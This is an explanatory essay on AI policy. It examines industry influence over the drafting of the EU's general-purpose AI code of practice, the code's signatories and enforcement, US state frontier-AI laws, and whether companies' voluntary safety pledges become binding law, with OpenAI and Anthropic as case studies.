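The AI Act sets out the duties of general-purpose model developers only in broad terms. A code of practice gives the details. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, and about 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts in four working groups.

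Some participants had more access than others. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation with the German group LobbyControl, the Commission invited model developers to special workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. Around 350 other organisations were limited to the working groups and large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance, voted on which ones the experts should answer, and couldn't unmute themselves. Sources said the Commission had promised to share the minutes of the developers' workshops but didn't. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant says officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

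In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" the developers. The developers were outnumbered, but *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says the Commission gave a few American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

Separate workshops for developers are defensible because somebody has to find out whether a proposed test is technically possible. Keeping the minutes from everyone else is much harder to defend, because other participants then can't correct a developer's claim or even know that the developer made it.

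The drafts changed in the developers' favour. Google and Microsoft used identical words in their lobby papers to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and it became one in the third draft. The third draft also replaced the second's "due diligence" on the copyright status of third-party data with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about it. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament protested. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that they included Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main negotiators, and thought the drafts were watering down the law.

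This evidence is stronger than that behind most accusations of regulatory capture, because the request, its wording and the later change are all documented. It still isn't conclusive. The experts may have had their own legal reasons for leaving discrimination off the compulsory list, and the investigators, who oppose corporate lobbying, relied partly on anonymous insiders. The Commission has also since said that developers of the most advanced models must address "threats to fundamental rights", so it hasn't dropped the issue of discrimination entirely.

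The consultants who helped organise the drafting also had commercial ties to developers. One of them, the French firm Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while supporting the Commission's AI Office. Insiders said the consultants mostly arranged meetings, but also summarised written comments for the drafters. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups planned to complain to the Ombudsman.

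### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

In August 2025, Kroet (2025) counted 26 first signatories to the EU's AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic also signed, but no Chinese company did. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the rest "overreach", TechInformed reports.

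The European Commission's online list of signatories has since shrunk from 28 names in an earlier copy to 21 in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Eight mostly little-known firms have disappeared and one has joined, and the page doesn't explain why. The Commission may have removed firms that don't develop general-purpose AI models. But this is still a small failure of durability, because a reader without the old list wouldn't know that those firms had ever signed.

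Signing the code differs from signing a summit pledge because the law applies whether or not a company signs. Meta, which did not sign, must meet the same legal duties as Google, which did. Signatories can show that they comply by following the code, while Meta has to find another way to prove it. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected them to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories also sit on a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code, so companies that helped to shape the text can also help to interpret it.

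So it matters whether the code is as strict as the Act. In February 2026, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into one possible gap after a member of the European Parliament complained. The Act requires developers to keep information on the energy they use to develop a model, but the code allegedly exempts them in some circumstances, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. The Commission said it had no power to assess individual elements of the code. If that is right, a concession a company won during drafting could survive even when officials think it was a mistake.

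Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office has gained 38 staff and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

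The first formal requests for information went out that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data and had stayed away from informal talks with the AI Office.

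These companies ignored a milder invitation and now face a regulator that, unlike the OECD, can fine them for a misleading answer. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The Commission may still use its powers timidly. Before they took effect, an official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). President Trump had just accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law.

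### Who speaks and who votes

In most international bodies, companies can speak but can't vote. The main ones work like this:

| Body | What companies can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Send written views and speak | Governments |
| International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency | Pay to join, propose text and speak | Governments, if there is a formal vote |
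| AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC | Send employees to draft standards | National standards bodies, with one vote each |
| AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | Send employees to draft standards | National standards bodies |
| IEEE, an engineers' association that also sets standards | Send employees to draft standards, and vote on some projects | Individuals or companies, depending on the project |
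| Advisory Forum for the EU's AI Act | Sit as members and give advice | The Commission, which can ignore the advice |

Companies have more influence over standards than the voting rules suggest, because a small group of people spends two or three years writing a standard before national bodies vote on it. A large developer can pay several engineers to attend every meeting, and if it has offices in several countries, its staff can sit on several national committees. A charity for disabled people might have half of one person's time. The Advisory Forum partly remedies this imbalance with two co-chairs, whom its members elected in November 2026. One represents commercial views, and the other, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial views.

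Standards can have nearly the force of law. A company that follows an official European standard for high-risk AI can generally presume that it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A standards committee can also delay a law without opposing it. The European standards were late, which was one of the reasons the EU gave for postponing its high-risk rules. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that some companies might be slowing such committees down on purpose. That is one person's suspicion, and standards for a new technology take a long time to write anyway. Public minutes would help show whether it is true. The Ombudsman is looking into how transparent the Commission's standard-making is, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

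### Promises that have become duties

Several practices that companies once only promised are now compulsory, or will be within weeks. This was the position in December 2026:

| Law | Main duties for developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document every general-purpose model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data; for the most advanced models, also assess and reduce severe risks | August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
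| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; register with the state; send it regular summaries of risks from internal use | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California, plus independent audits | Start of 2027 |

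All four laws also include incident reporting. New York's strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The EU has turned the 2023 promise on watermarks into law. Since August 2026, AI-generated content has had to carry marks that software can read, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

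The EU can fine a large developer far more than California or New York can. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, plus $1,000 a day for some failures to file. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company $600 million. In the American states, bad publicity and the risk of losing a lawsuit will probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

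New York's law closes one of the gaps in the Seoul commitments, which gave nobody the authority to decide whether a company had broken them. From January, New York's Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its published framework, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. These rules make companies' promises much easier to check and much more likely to last.

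The company still writes the framework, however. If it can be penalized for breaking a precise promise, its lawyers have a reason to prefer a vague one. New York officials can limit this only by pushing back on frameworks that are too vague to enforce. The state has set up an office to oversee large developers and a university centre to help review their frameworks, and the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit in November.

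The RAISE Act also became milder in some respects on its way into law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The National Law Review's guide to the final law lists no such duty. The governor's amendments also lowered the penalties, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. But another change broadened the law, from disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people to those with more than 50 victims.

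The American state laws could still be short-lived. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

### Do pledges build laws or delay them?

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to frontier safety policies as an example of promises that became law. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, companies promised in Seoul to write more, and California made them compulsory in January 2026. Lawmakers could copy what companies had already tried, so they didn't have to guess what was feasible. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues against a central government regulator. It warns that lawyers, teachers, media companies and others whose income AI threatens would also try to capture one.

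Critics say the same history shows delay. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, EU negotiators weakened most of the binding duties for general-purpose models in December 2023 and left important protections to a voluntary code. The drafters then softened the code. The Commission could not fine a developer under the Act until August 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT launched.

Both sides expect pledges to come before laws, so that order can't settle the argument. A more revealing test is whether the demanding parts of a pledge make it into law, and the record there is mixed. The commitment to publish a framework carried over everywhere. The promise to stop carried over into the EU's code, whose signatories may go ahead with a model only if they find its severe risks acceptable, though they largely decide for themselves what "acceptable" means. New York dropped the audit requirement,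 but Illinois later included one.

Another good test is whether companies support bills that would bind them to what they have already promised. A company that keeps its promise should lose little from such a law, and would gain from its competitors being bound too. If it opposes the law, it may not be keeping the promise, or it may want to remain free to drop it. The test only works on individual provisions, because a company can honestly object to something else in the same bill.

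### OpenAI's record

OpenAI has called for regulation since 2023. In May of that year, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful models. A month later, *Time* magazine published a 2022 paper in which OpenAI argued to EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The company may have changed its position between the paper and the testimony.

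OpenAI's later record is harder to explain in that way. In August 2024, three months after promising in Seoul to publish a safety framework, it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required one. It argued that the federal government should regulate such risks. But the bill also included annual audits and new legal liability, which nobody had promised in Seoul, so OpenAI's opposition doesn't prove that it was unwilling to be bound by its pledge. The governor vetoed the bill.

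A year later, OpenAI asked the governor to treat a developer as meeting California's requirements if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This supports the critics more directly, since a voluntary agreement would have replaced a legal duty. OpenAI argued that companies shouldn't have to satisfy 50 different sets of state rules. That burden is real, though it is greater for small firms than for OpenAI. California passed SB 53 anyway. That December, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after agreeing to bring it closer to California's law, and OpenAI expressed support.

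Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped found a political fund that Birhane and colleagues describe as promoting "industry-friendly policies". He did so as an individual, so this is weaker evidence about the company than its own letters.

Anthropic's record is broadly similar but friendlier to state laws. It asked California to weaken SB 1047, then said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. It later endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. By then Anthropic had been publishing a safety framework for two years, so the law required it to do little that was new.

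Both companies were most willing to support laws that matched what they already did. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues to expect this, because large companies may like laws that require their existing practices and force competitors to catch up. If this pattern holds generally, each side of the dispute is partly right, because pledges make it easier to pass a law that requires current practice but also give companies an argument against anything stricter.

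Audits will soon provide a clearer test of whether companies mean what they promise. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to let an outsider assess their controls. Illinois is about to make independent audits compulsory, and other states may do the same. A signatory that lobbies against those bills will have to explain why it objects to a duty it has already accepted in public.
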